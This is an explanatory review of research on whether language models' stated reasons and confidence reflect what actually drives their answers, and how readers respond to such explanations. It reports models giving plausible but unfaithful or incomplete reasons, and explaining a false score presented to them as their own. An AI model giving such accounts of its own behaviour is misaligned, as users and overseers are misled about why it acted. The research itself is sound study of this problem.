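The models were right most often when they stated low confidence and least often when they stated high confidence, though accuracy at high and medium confidence differed only slightly. But their explanations helped observers more at higher confidence. The normalised gain works out at about 37% for high confidence, 32% for medium and 11% for low. Only 2% of the predictions concerned low-confidence answers, so the comparison between high and medium matters most.

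In every Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 model tested, explanations of high-confidence answers produced a larger gain than explanations of medium-confidence ones. For Claude Opus 4.5, the gain was 16.8 points at high confidence and 8.9 at medium. Of the ten open models, which are mostly smaller, five had a larger gain at high confidence and five at medium. Qwen3-8B, for example, gained 9.2 points at high confidence and 11.7 at medium.

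One possible explanation is that models are confident when the evidence in a case is one-sided. If every feature points to heart disease, changing one of them probably won't change the model's answer, whether or not the patient has heart disease. An observer can see this from an explanation that lists all the features. This also fits Kumaran's finding that stated confidence is more closely related to a model's readiness to stand by its answer than to whether the answer is correct. Researchers could test this explanation by comparing high- and medium-confidence cases in which the model's answer was equally likely to change.

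The models' explanations in this experiment gave reasons for a diagnosis or a prediction. Nobody asked the models why their confidence was medium and not high, so the experiment doesn't measure whether they could have explained it. The result therefore isn't evidence that a model's account of its confidence is trustworthy.

### Changing the factors behind a score

*Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing models' stated reasons for a score. The researchers tested five models, one of them at four levels of reasoning effort. Each model rated the risk of a prompt from 1 to 5, then named the three factors that had most influenced its rating. The researchers built each of the 100 prompts by adding three or four risky passages to a harmless request, so they could remove one passage and leave the rest unchanged.

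They measured two things about each factor, using three runs each time:

necessity = share of runs in which removing the factor changes the score

sufficiency = share of runs in which keeping only that factor, with the harmless request, gives the original score

The order in which a model listed its reasons partly matched their influence on the score. The average rank correlation was 0.431 with necessity and 0.580 with sufficiency, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But models often left out a passage that had more influence than the third reason they listed. Removing the third reason changed the score in only about 22% of runs, while removing the most influential unlisted passage changed it in about 37% of the runs that had one.

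The models also cited jailbreak attempts, which are efforts to talk a model out of its safety rules, most often, although plainly harmful requests and requests for illegal advice had more effect on the scores. A jailbreak attempt is an obvious reason for a safety monitor to give, much as missing context is for a chatbot that sorts isolated words.

As a control, Pawar and colleagues replaced a cited passage with another of the same type. The stated reason should still have applied, but the score changed in about 31% to 33% of runs. Some of the effect of removing a passage may therefore come from its wording rather than the kind of risk the model named. The measure also counts a one-point change the same as a four-point change, so it can't show how much of a deduction each reason accounts for.

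With more reasoning, GPT-5.4 chose its factors better. Without reasoning, in 25% of cases it left out a factor with higher sufficiency than one it cited. At high reasoning effort, this fell to 3%. However, the task left little room for omissions, because a model that cites three factors can't leave any out when the prompt has only three risky passages. When the same model matched clients with financial advisors using 18 client features, the rate fell from 76% to 40%. More reasoning didn't consistently improve the order of the cited factors.

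Low necessity doesn't always mean that a reason is false, since several risky passages may each be enough to produce the same score.

### True reasons that don't change the outcome

Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, studied this problem in cases where the true reasons are known exactly. He gave 20 models a set of rules, a request and the decision to deny it, then asked them to explain the denial. The rules came from software access systems and American benefit programmes. The models didn't make these decisions, so their explanations aren't self-explanations, but the study shows how a true reason can still be useless to someone who acts on it.

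In one case, a family applying for public housing has more than $100,000 in assets and owns a suitable home, either of which is enough to exclude it. Gemma 4 12B explained that the family's assets were too high. This was correct, but if the family reduced its assets and applied again, it would be denied for owning the home.

Arunkumar tested whether any change to the facts an explanation cites could reverse the decision. When several reasons each justify a denial, an explanation passes only if it cites at least one fact from every reason. In six of the seven rule systems, explanations that cited only one of several reasons almost never passed. Of the 17,859 explanations that cited a true reason in full, 37% failed, meaning the person would still have been denied no matter how the cited facts changed.

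Checking whether the cited reason was true did not identify which explanations would get a request approved if acted on. When a request had several reasons for denial, this check had an AUROC of 0.49, no better than chance. LLM judges had similar trouble when asked whether the reasons were correct. GPT-6 Luna gave high ratings to 84% of explanations, and its ratings had an AUROC of only 0.62. Its AUROC was 0.97 when it was asked instead whether acting on the explanation would get the request approved.

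In cases with several reasons, the strongest commercial models gave explanations that could lead to approval 92% to 99% of the time, compared with 23% to 70% for models with 8 to 21 billion parameters. In cases with four or more independent reasons, the strongest models averaged 84%. These figures are generous because an explanation counted as useful if it cited the right facts, even if it didn't say how to change them. When Arunkumar asked three smaller models what the person should change and followed their advice exactly, the advice worked only 17% to 21% of the time.

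Fixing a problem that a chatbot names may or may not raise its score, depending on how the score is structured. Suppose the chatbot starts at 100 and takes off 5 points for missing context and 10 for rare words. If the user supplies the context, the score rises from 85 to 90. But if the chatbot instead caps the score at 85 while any problem remains, the score rises only when the user both supplies the context and replaces the rare words.

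Missing context is a real reason for the deduction in both cases, so the chatbot didn't necessarily make it up if the score stays the same after one fix. The reason was still incomplete, though, and a user who made the fix to recover the 15 points has wasted the effort.

In Arunkumar's study, asking for every reason raised the success rate of 14 open models by 14 to 61 percentage points, although the longer explanations from smaller models usually included more irrelevant facts. These models could consult written rules, an advantage a chatbot lacks when it explains its own score. When Gemma 4 31B had to explain denials without seeing the rules, its success rate fell from 97% to 58%.

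### What an outsider could have guessed

A stated reason can also be correct without coming from self-knowledge. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued this about people in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

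In another experiment, students read about a woman applying for a job and rated her on qualities such as intelligence and likeability. The versions they read varied in details such as whether she was attractive or had spilled coffee at her interview. The students then said how much each detail had influenced them. Except for the ratings of intelligence, their reports bore little relation to the actual effects. But the reports closely matched the guesses of people who hadn't read the file and were asked how such details would affect a judgement.

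Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain themselves using shared theories about what causes what. These theories can be right, as they were when people explained how they judged someone's intelligence, because most people know that good grades make a person seem clever. An accurate report is therefore weak evidence that someone observed their own thinking.

Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that the experiments set an unfair standard. Each shopper saw the stockings in one arrangement, and the effect of position appears only when researchers compare many choices. So a shopper couldn't have known about the effect, however well she remembered her own reasoning.

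### Whether models have privileged access

A language model has privileged access if it knows something about itself that an outside model can't learn from the same observable behaviour. Mayne and colleagues tested for this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. If any sensible explanation would do, the replacement should help observers as much as the original.

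| Model family | Normalised gain with own explanation | With another model's explanation | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

Models' own explanations were better than another model's in every model family, and the differences are too consistent to be chance. But another model's explanation still gave 88% to 95% of the benefit, and using the model's own added at most about one correct prediction in 100. Most of a self-explanation's usefulness comes from things any good model would write about that case, as Nisbett and Wilson would have expected.

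The small remaining advantage may not come from privileged access either. The replacement explanations were other models' reasons for their own answers, so none was an attempt to explain how the original model decides. An outsider who had studied that model's past answers might do better. A model may also repeat the same arguments for similar patients. If those arguments shape its answers, reading them once will help to predict its later answers, even if the model observes nothing inside itself.

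A fairer test also trains the outside model that makes the competing predictions. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues trained Llama 3 70B to predict features of its own replies to hypothetical prompts, and trained GPT-4o on the same kind of data to predict those features of Llama's replies. Llama's predictions were correct 48.5% of the time and GPT-4o's 31.8%, although GPT-4o was the more capable model.

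Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to describe what their internal features represent, what happens when researchers alter their activations, and which parts of the input affect their answers. On all three tasks, a model trained to explain itself did better than other models trained to explain it, even more capable ones. However, the other models did better the more they resembled the model they were explaining.

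That dependence on similarity matters because a model resembles itself more than any other model. Song and colleagues have argued that this alone can explain results like Binder's. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they compared models' stated judgements about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, with the probabilities the models assign to sentences. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

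*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) describes another test by Song and colleagues, in which a model's general knowledge should help it less. Four models wrote sentences at low or high temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. They then estimated the temperature from their own sentences and from sentences written by other models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that they were no better at estimating their own temperature than that of other models. They could recognise strange writing but had no special information about the setting that produced it.

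*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) probably contains the most relevant test for a chatbot's reasons, because it concerns the causes of ordinary behaviour. The researchers' software finds odd responses to realistic prompts and edits the prompts to find what caused the responses. For example, Gemma 3 27B misread a line of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed two values from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30. The original names had suggested a range that the code didn't produce.

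The researchers then trained models to predict whether such an edit would change their own behaviour. Training helped, and the improvement carried over to new kinds of prompts. But when they trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on data about themselves and each other, each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. The trained models also did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which had no special training and only read the conversation.

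Training models to write open-ended explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weak observers, but their specific predictions were often wrong and misled strong observers. Karvonen and colleagues also gave an observer three tools for reading the target model's activations, and none improved its predictions. One tool's descriptions usually mentioned both the feature and the behaviour, but included a causal link between them for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect.

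These results conflict less than they seem. A model is often a better guide to its own habits than a very different model is, but this advantage shrinks or disappears when the other model is similar or well trained, or when the question is about a process rather than an answer. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, accepts that models are better at modelling themselves, since the explainer and its subject have the same learned concepts, but doesn't think this shows any awareness of how they process information.

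### Reporting weights and inserted concepts

Two other experiments give the model something to report that it couldn't easily guess. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) trained models to make choices, such as which flat to buy, using randomly generated weights for features like natural light and quiet. The training data included the choices but not the weights. When asked how heavily each feature counted, the models reported their weights accurately. Further training improved their reports, including reports about other decisions.

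This is the best evidence that a model could explain a deduction correctly. A model couldn't use common sense to guess that it gives twice as much weight to light as to quiet, because the researchers chose those weights at random. The models may still have worked out the weights indirectly, by considering which flats they would choose. That might be good enough for a user. If a chatbot can predict how it would score a list with more context, it has a sound basis for naming the lack of context as the reason for a deduction, whether or not it remembers how it reached the original score.

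Lindsey tested awareness of an internal state more directly. He added the activations associated with a concept to a model while it was running and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. At the most effective settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept only about 20% of the time, but it couldn't have inferred the concept from the text, because nothing in the conversation mentioned it. Knowing that a concept is present is also easier than knowing that it lowered a score by 15 points.

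### Where the comparison with people fails

Like Nisbett and Wilson's participants, language models cite factors that commonly matter, overlook odd influences such as a label or a position, and give reasons that an outsider could have supplied. They learned to explain themselves largely from text written by people, so they have probably absorbed people's theories about what causes what.

Researchers can run a model on the same list hundreds of times, with and without context, and measure what affects that model. They can't do this with the shoppers who chose between stockings, because a shopper remembers her earlier choice. Repeated runs largely answer Smith and Miller's objection about measurement, since researchers no longer have to compare different individuals. They don't answer the point about fairness, because a chatbot that has scored a list once has no access to the score it would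 have given with more context.

Reasoning models also write down some of their working and may still have that text when the user asks for a reason, whereas a person has only memory. In Mayne and colleagues' experiment, though, the advantage of a model's own explanation didn't grow steadily with more reasoning, and GPT-5.2's largest advantage, 8.9 points, came with reasoning turned off.

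## How readers respond to a stated reason

A chatbot's reason can change how much a reader trusts its answer, whether or not the reason is faithful. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues had 301 people in the United States read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o. Each participant saw 40 answers, to either multiple-choice exam questions or trivia questions, and estimated the probability that each was right.

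In the first experiment, the answers came with the models' usual explanations and no confidence score. The researchers calculated each model's internal confidence from token probabilities. For trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true" as the measure of its confidence.

### What readers believed

GPT-3.5 got 55% of its questions right and PaLM 2 got 50%, and participants generally thought the models were more accurate than that. The researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models probably did worse than usual. Participants who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would therefore have overestimated how well these models did.

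That can't explain why readers were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' internal confidence had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, while the readers' estimates reached only 0.59 to 0.60. Part of this gap may arise because the printed AUROC formula gives no credit for ties, which are probably more common in readers' estimates than in token probabilities. Readers who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were not noticeably better at telling which answers were right.

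In the second experiment, the researchers told the models to sound unsure, somewhat sure or sure, regardless of their internal confidence. Each wording came with a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words), a short one (24 to 34 words) or none. Readers were more confident when the wording was surer and when the explanation was longer. But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with a long explanation (AUROC 0.54) than with only a statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]" (0.57).

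Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence. From their existing data, they kept only the ratings where the two happened to match, for example where a reader had seen "I am not sure" on an answer with a low token probability. In this subset, readers' estimates were closer to the models' accuracy and better separated right answers from wrong ones.

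However, the readers' own answers to the exam questions didn't improve, apparently because they knew too little to replace an answer they doubted. The matching also used token probabilities, which a chatbot user can't normally see. A chatbot that chose its wording from its stated confidence would help readers only as far as that confidence predicted its mistakes, and on the ECG recordings it barely did.

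### Agreement with right and wrong answers

Two later studies compared answers with and without explanations. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 people obscure two-choice questions, along with answers from a fictitious chatbot. Some answers came with an explanation, links to sources or both. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati had high school graduates judge answers to hard maths and science problems, with 25 people in each condition.

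| Task | What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure facts | Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Obscure facts | Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Obscure facts | Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Obscure facts | Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |
| Exam problems | Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Exam problems | Explanation for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
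| Exam problems | Model's full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Exam problems | Summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Exam problems | Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

When Theta gave no sources, people accepted its wrong answers more often than its right ones, probably because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.

Without sources, explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11 to 14 points. They raised acceptance of wrong answers by 4.6 and 3.8 points, which could be due to chance. But when Theta also gave sources, adding an explanation raised acceptance of wrong answers by 8.7 points, which is less likely to be due to chance.

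An explanation can therefore make readers more accurate overall without helping them to spot mistakes. In the results without sources, it gained them 11 points when Theta was right and cost them 4.6 when it was wrong. If q is the share of Theta's answers that are right, the net change in readers' accuracy is

11q − 4.6(1 − q)

This is positive whenever q is above about 0.29. If a chatbot is usually right, readers gain simply by agreeing with it more often.

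Explanations also discouraged further questions. When Theta was wrong, 65.3% of people said they were likely to ask a follow-up question if it gave only an answer, compared with 27.6% if it also gave an explanation. This may matter more than the change in agreement for a user wondering about a deduction, since users have little reason to test an explanation that seems complete.

Some explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, which gave readers a way to catch the error. Theta wrote that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. Readers agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it didn't. Only three explanations had contradictions, so the difference may partly reflect those three questions.

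In the exam study, readers accepted wrong answers least often when they saw arguments both for and against the answer. Their acceptance rate was 7 points lower than when they saw the answer alone, but each condition had only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the difference could easily be chance. Palod and colleagues define "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. They conclude that one-sided explanations increase it, but it was highest, at 47.3%, when readers saw no explanation.

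### Separating the reason from the number

The second experiment by Steyvers and colleagues comes closest to separating the effect of a reason from the effect of stated confidence, because it varied both. Less confident wording lowered readers' confidence, and adding even a short reason raised it. The statistical evidence for the reason's effect was strong, but the comparison seems to pool all three levels of stated confidence, so a reason for being sure may still affect readers differently from a reason for doubt.

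According to Palod and colleagues' summary, a 2020 study by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found that showing people confidence scores alone brought their trust closer to a system's accuracy but didn't improve their decisions. That study used an older kind of AI system, not a chatbot.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking uncertainty on individual tokens made people agree with a model more. Giving one level of uncertainty for the whole answer didn't increase agreement, but it made people less confident in their own final answers.

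Reasons don't always increase trust. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, showed 270 Reddit users an AI assistant with or without a brief rationale. The rationale had no reliable effect on any of six outcomes, including how intelligent the assistant seemed.

None of these experiments compares "85%" alone with "85%, because the words lacked context", so the effect of adding a reason to a numerical score remains unmeasured.

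### Convincing explanations that report nothing

Experiments with readers measure whether explanations persuade them and whether they rely on the answers, but a persuasive explanation needn't be faithful. Kim and colleagues produced Theta's explanations by asking ChatGPT why a particular answer was correct, even when it was wrong. The researchers had chosen the answer, so the explanation couldn't report how ChatGPT had reached it. Readers still rated the quality of the justification for wrong answers 5.51 out of 7 with an explanation, compared with 2.81 without one.

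In the exam study, DeepSeek-R1 answered the problems, and a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the one-sided explanations afterward. Readers said that 83.0% of these explanations helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% of R1's own written reasoning. R1's reasoning may not be faithful either, and it is probably harder to read, but it at least came from the model that gave the answer.

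Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024), in *Why Would You Suggest That?*, tested deliberately false explanations. They asked 99 people to imagine themselves as reporters choosing a headline with help from a chatbot. Participants trusted responses with false explanations about as much as the others when they rated each response separately, but ranked the responses with false explanations lower when they compared them side by side.

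This doesn't show that people can recognise unfaithful explanations by comparing them. The researchers didn't check whether the other explanations were faithful, and participants may have marked down the false ones because they sounded odd. Chatbot users also normally see one reason at a time, as participants did when they rated explanations separately.

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) describes trust as an attitude and reliance as a choice, so someone can distrust a chatbot and still use its answer for lack of a better one. Neither trust nor reliance measures what produced the answer. A perfectly faithful reason, such as "I usually write 85", might not change readers' trust or reliance if they found it strange.

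### What "likely" means to a reader

When a chatbot gives its confidence in words, the reader has to guess what percentage the words stand for. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) compared the percentages that models assigned to 17 expressions with the results of a survey of 123 people. The study appeared in *npj Complexity* in 2026, but it used old models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

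GPT-4's percentages differed significantly from people's for 12 of the 17 expressions. The medians were 15 points apart for "likely", 10 points apart for "probable" and "unlikely", and the same for "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even". Kejriwal (2026), in *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem*, gives the example of a model that uses "likely" to mean 80% when a reader takes it to mean about 65%.

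In that example, the reader would think the model was withholding 35 points when the intended number was 20. If the model's stated reason was missing context, the reader would also overestimate how much the missing context mattered.

People also disagree with each other about what words like "likely" mean. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) cites a 1982 study by Beyth-Marom in which the middle half of responses for "likely" ran from 55% to 85%. That 30-point spread is twice the gap between GPT-4 and the typical person, so even a model that matched the human median would mislead many readers.

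It is also unclear how well a model's interpretation of a word predicts when it will use that word. Tang and colleagues tested use separately. They gave GPT-4 lists of 20 measurements and asked it to choose a phrase for the chance that the next measurement would fall in a given range. Its choices were more consistent than random ones but far from perfectly consistent.

If a user asks a chatbot what percentage it meant by "likely", the chatbot might make a new estimate and present it as what the word meant. This could happen because models' readings of probability words shift with their own beliefs about the statement, much more than people's do, according to earlier research described in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026). Asking for a number from the start avoids this problem, though the number may still be badly calibrated.

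### Whether a modest reason earns trust

A chatbot that says "I lacked context" might seem more trustworthy because it sounds candid. Readers may think a chatbot that admits one limit is unlikely to be hiding others. No study appears to have tested this directly, and the nearest evidence is mixed.

Readers usually trust a system less when it admits doubt. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment with 404 people who answered medical questions. When the system began with "I'm not sure, but...", participants had less confidence in it and agreed with it less often. They also answered more accurately, apparently because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers. An impersonal opening, "It's not clear, but...", had weaker effects that weren't statistically significant.

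Warnings about chatbots in general also lower trust. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested 500 people and found that detailed information about the risks of using chatbots for health questions lowered trust by 0.45 standard deviations compared with a generic disclaimer. Those warnings came from the researchers, though, and readers might give a chatbot some credit for volunteering one.

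*Making Sense of AI Limitations* (2025) gives the hypothesis some support. It reports that understanding the limits of AI helped people in organisations trust it. But they learned about those limits partly by using the systems, and successful projects also built their trust. Reading one sentence about missing context gives people much less experience than that.

A model's reasoning can persuade people even when they know the model lacks important information. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), the researchers told participants that the AI had no data on a crucial feature called "Personality Fit". Participants agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with extensive reasoning. The length of the reasoning made almost no difference, unlike in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues.

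A weaker form of the hypothesis is more plausible. Readers may trust a chatbot somewhat less when it takes points off its own score, and a sensible reason may restore part of that trust. "I lacked context" may be especially effective because it attributes the lower score to the task rather than to the chatbot's ability, which also makes it less candid than it sounds.

Researchers could test this by showing people the same list of 40 words sorted by a chatbot, with one of four versions of the chatbot's grade for its own work: 100%, 85% with no reason, 85% because it lacked context, or 85% because it often confuses categories. If candour earns trust, readers should trust the chatbot that admits confusion at least as much as the one that cites a lack of context. If they trust only the one that cites a lack of context, its reason is probably working as an excuse.

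## How to check a particular reason

A user with only a chat window can test a stated reason if it names something the user can change. For example, if the stated reason is missing context, the user can supply it and see whether the score rises. In the word-sorting example, the test works best if the chatbot scores each word separately instead of giving one score for the whole list.

### An experiment with 800 queries

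The user picks 20 words with several common meanings, such as "seal", and 20 with only one, such as "giraffe". The user should check a dictionary to decide which group a word belongs to. If the user instead picked words that had scored low before, many would score higher the next time by chance.

The chatbot gets each word in two versions, alone and with a sentence that makes its meaning clear, such as "The seal slid off the rock and dived for fish." It names a category and states the chance, from 0 to 100, that the category is right. Running both versions of all 40 words ten times takes 800 queries. Each query needs a new chat with any memory feature turned off, or the chatbot will see its earlier scores.

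Suppose the average scores come out like this (all results for this experiment are invented):

| Words | Alone | With a clarifying sentence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 70 | 92 | +22 |
| Clear | 93 | 94 | +1 |

The clear words show what an extra sentence does when there is no ambiguity to remove, so the user subtracts their change:

(92 − 70) − (94 − 93) = 21

Context raised the scores of ambiguous words by 21 points more than those of clear ones, which supports the stated reason. If both groups had risen by 22 points, the chatbot would have been responding to the extra text whether or not a word was ambiguous.

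If all four averages are close to 85, the reason has no support. The chatbot gives about the same score to "seal" and "giraffe", with or without added context, so a user who supplies context won't recover the missing 15 points. Ambiguity might still be a real cause of uncertainty, but the chatbot's habit of writing 85 could hide its effect.

### How many runs are enough

Single scores are unreliable. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), judges scored each response ten times, and at least a fifth of the ratings differed from the most frequent score. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), Qwen 3 gave the same judgement in all three runs for only 61.3% of cases on one benchmark.

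Average scores are much steadier than results on individual prompts. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts, then repeated everything unchanged at temperature zero. The outcome changed for 21.2% of prompts, but the overall score moved by about one point.

Whether 800 queries are necessary depends on the size of the effect. Suppose the benefit of context differs from word to word with a standard deviation of 10 points, and scores for the same prompt vary between runs with a standard deviation of 8. With n runs of each version, the standard error of the 21-point difference, which is the typical size of a chance error, is

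√(2 × (10² + 2 × 8²/n) / 20)

The standard error is about 4.8 points with one run of each version and 3.4 with ten. An effect of 21 points would therefore stand out after one run of each, or 80 queries. Extra runs matter more for individual words. For "seal" alone, the standard error of the change falls from about 11 points with one run of each version to 3.6 with ten.

The user should also decide beforehand how large a difference counts as support. Karvonen and colleagues collected 30 responses to each edited prompt. They counted an edit as having an effect if it changed how often a behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if the change was 15 points or less. They counted results in between as neither. A user of the word test might treat a difference above 10 points as support and one below 3 as no support.

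### A control sentence

The clear words don't rule out the possibility that any added sentence would raise an ambiguous word's score, perhaps because the prompt looks more complete. To check this, the user can run the ambiguous words again with an irrelevant sentence of the same length, such as "The meeting began at nine and ended just before lunch." This adds 200 queries. If the average stays near 70, the meaning of the clarifying sentence mattered. If it rises to 90, then 20 of the 22 points came from adding a sentence, regardless of its meaning.

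*Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) describes a similar test on choices instead of scores. Small open models read short profiles of several candidates, chose one to answer a question, and said what was missing from the profile of a candidate they had ruled out. Rastogi then added a sentence with the missing fact to that profile and asked again.

In one case, Llama 3.1 8B ruled out a film because its profile didn't mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence saying the director had died in 2010, the model chose that film and cited the new sentence. Adding an irrelevant sentence of about the same length instead didn't change its choice. The claim about the director's death was false, but that didn't matter for the test because the model's stated reason was only that the profile didn't mention a death.

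The overall results were mixed. Out of about 380 choices with three models and four candidates, the missing fact changed 25 that the irrelevant sentence didn't, and the irrelevant sentence changed 7 that the missing fact didn't. This is good evidence of an effect, but a small one, since most choices stayed the same. With three other models, the counts were 10 and 6, a difference that could easily be chance.

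The sentence's position mattered too. In a version with six candidates, the same irrelevant sentence changed 36 choices only when it was in the rejected candidate's profile, and 9 only when it was in the profile of a candidate the model hadn't mentioned. The word test should therefore put every added sentence directly after the word. The sentences should also read equally naturally. When Rastogi looked only at the pairs closest in fluency, the advantage of the missing fact shrank and was no longer statistically significant.

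His pilot also found that when models said a specific fact was missing, the profile contained it about 32% of the time. A user should therefore start with a free check of whether the problem the chatbot names is really there.

### Why one cause doesn't explain the whole deduction

In the supportive result above, the 40 words without context score an average of 81.5, a deduction of 18.5 points from 100. With context, the average is 93 and the deduction is 7. Context recovers 11.5 of the 18.5 points, or about 62%. The other 7 points have another source. The chatbot may rarely give a score above 95, or it may be unsure where one category ends and another begins.

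Causes can overlap, so the 62% isn't a fixed share due to ambiguity. Replacing only the rare words might also recover 11.5 points, although the two changes together can't recover more than 18.5.

Several reasons can also have a common source. Arunkumar found that citing a single reason was enough in only one rule system, which was based on GitHub's permissions. In that system, all the reasons for a denial involved the user's role. A chatbot's deductions might also share a cause. If the rare words on a list are also the ambiguous ones, a clarifying sentence could remove both problems, and the user would blame ambiguity for points lost because the words were rare.

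The word test scores each word separately, but the original mark covered the whole list. To check whether context affects that mark too, the user can run another 20 queries, ten with the bare list and ten with a clarifying sentence after every word. If the scores for single words rise with context but the overall mark stays at 85%, missing context lowers the chatbot's confidence in single words but doesn't explain the mark.

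Even a clear result is evidence only about the score. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) argues that finding out whether the explanation drew on the real cause would require examining the model's internals, which a chat user can't do.

### Repeating the request

Few people will send even 80 queries to check one stated reason. A quicker check is to make the same request in ten new chats and compare the reasons the model gives.

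In a small experiment reported in *CLEV* (2025), a GPT judge marked 100 answers as true or false, five times each. Its verdicts never changed between runs, but its explanations for the same verdict often cited different supporting facts. Several facts can support one verdict, so the explanations weren't necessarily false. But if ten chats all produce a confidence score of 85%, and the stated reason is missing context in four, rare words in three and overlapping categories in three, the user has no good reason to prefer the one that came up first.

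Comparing only chats that gave the same score helps, because a reason may change simply to fit a different number. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), researchers told models to secretly choose one of ten options. The models' later answers were spread across all ten because nothing had fixed a choice in advance. Once a model named an option, its explanation fit that option. When the researchers instead wrote a choice and a reason for it into the conversation beforehand, the models gave the supplied reason.

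Getting the same reason repeatedly doesn't confirm it, because a chatbot may give a stock answer every time. The user can test for this by asking about a list of 40 unambiguous words. If the chatbot still cites missing context, its reason doesn't depend on whether the words are ambiguous. If it no longer does, the reason at least depends on the list, though the score may not.

### Showing the chatbot a false score

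The user can also paste the sorted list into a new chat and write "You gave this 60%. Why did you take off 40 points?", even though the chatbot gave it 85%. If the chatbot blames ambiguous words without questioning the number, it has explained a deduction it never made.

Psychologists call the human version of this choice blindness. Rastogi cites a study in which people received a photograph of a face they hadn't chosen and had to explain why they had picked it. At most 26% noticed the swap, and the rest gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

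*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) adapts the method to 15 language models. Each model chose between two responses, and the researchers calmly told it that it had preferred the other one. In a second condition, they described its choice correctly but urged it to reconsider. A third condition used neither a false claim nor pressure. Comparing the three conditions distinguishes accepting a false record from giving in to pressure. A user can copy part of this design by asking about the true 85% in the same words used for the false figure and comparing the two replies.

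The word "you" may affect the result. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that a model tended to stick with an earlier answer shown as its own. The tendency largely disappeared when the researchers attributed the answer to another model. That experiment was about answers, but a chatbot may also defend a false score because it is presented as its own. It is therefore worth also presenting the 60% as another chatbot's score.

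Even if the chatbot justifies the false score, the reason it gave for the real 85% could still be faithful. In a new chat, it has no record of its earlier score and may go along with the user just to be polite. In the original chat, it can correct the number by reading the conversation, without knowing how it produced the score.

The user shouldn't ask for a new score in the same chat, because the false score might influence the new one. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) describes a way to measure this influence. A judge model scores an answer from 0 to 5, sometimes after seeing a randomly chosen low score that the prompt presents as an earlier evaluation. In another condition, the prompt says that the answer is a revision but gives no score, which helps separate the effect of the earlier evaluation from the effect of knowing that the answer was revised.

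### Asking another chatbot

A user can give the sorted list and the 85% to a different chatbot and ask why the first one might have taken off 15 points. If the second chatbot also cites missing context, giving that reason required no special knowledge of how the first chatbot works. The two will probably agree often, since Mayne and colleagues found that observers got most of the benefit of a model's own explanation from one written by another model.

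Agreement doesn't make the reason false, however, and disagreement doesn't make it true, because an unusual reason may simply be an unusual invention.

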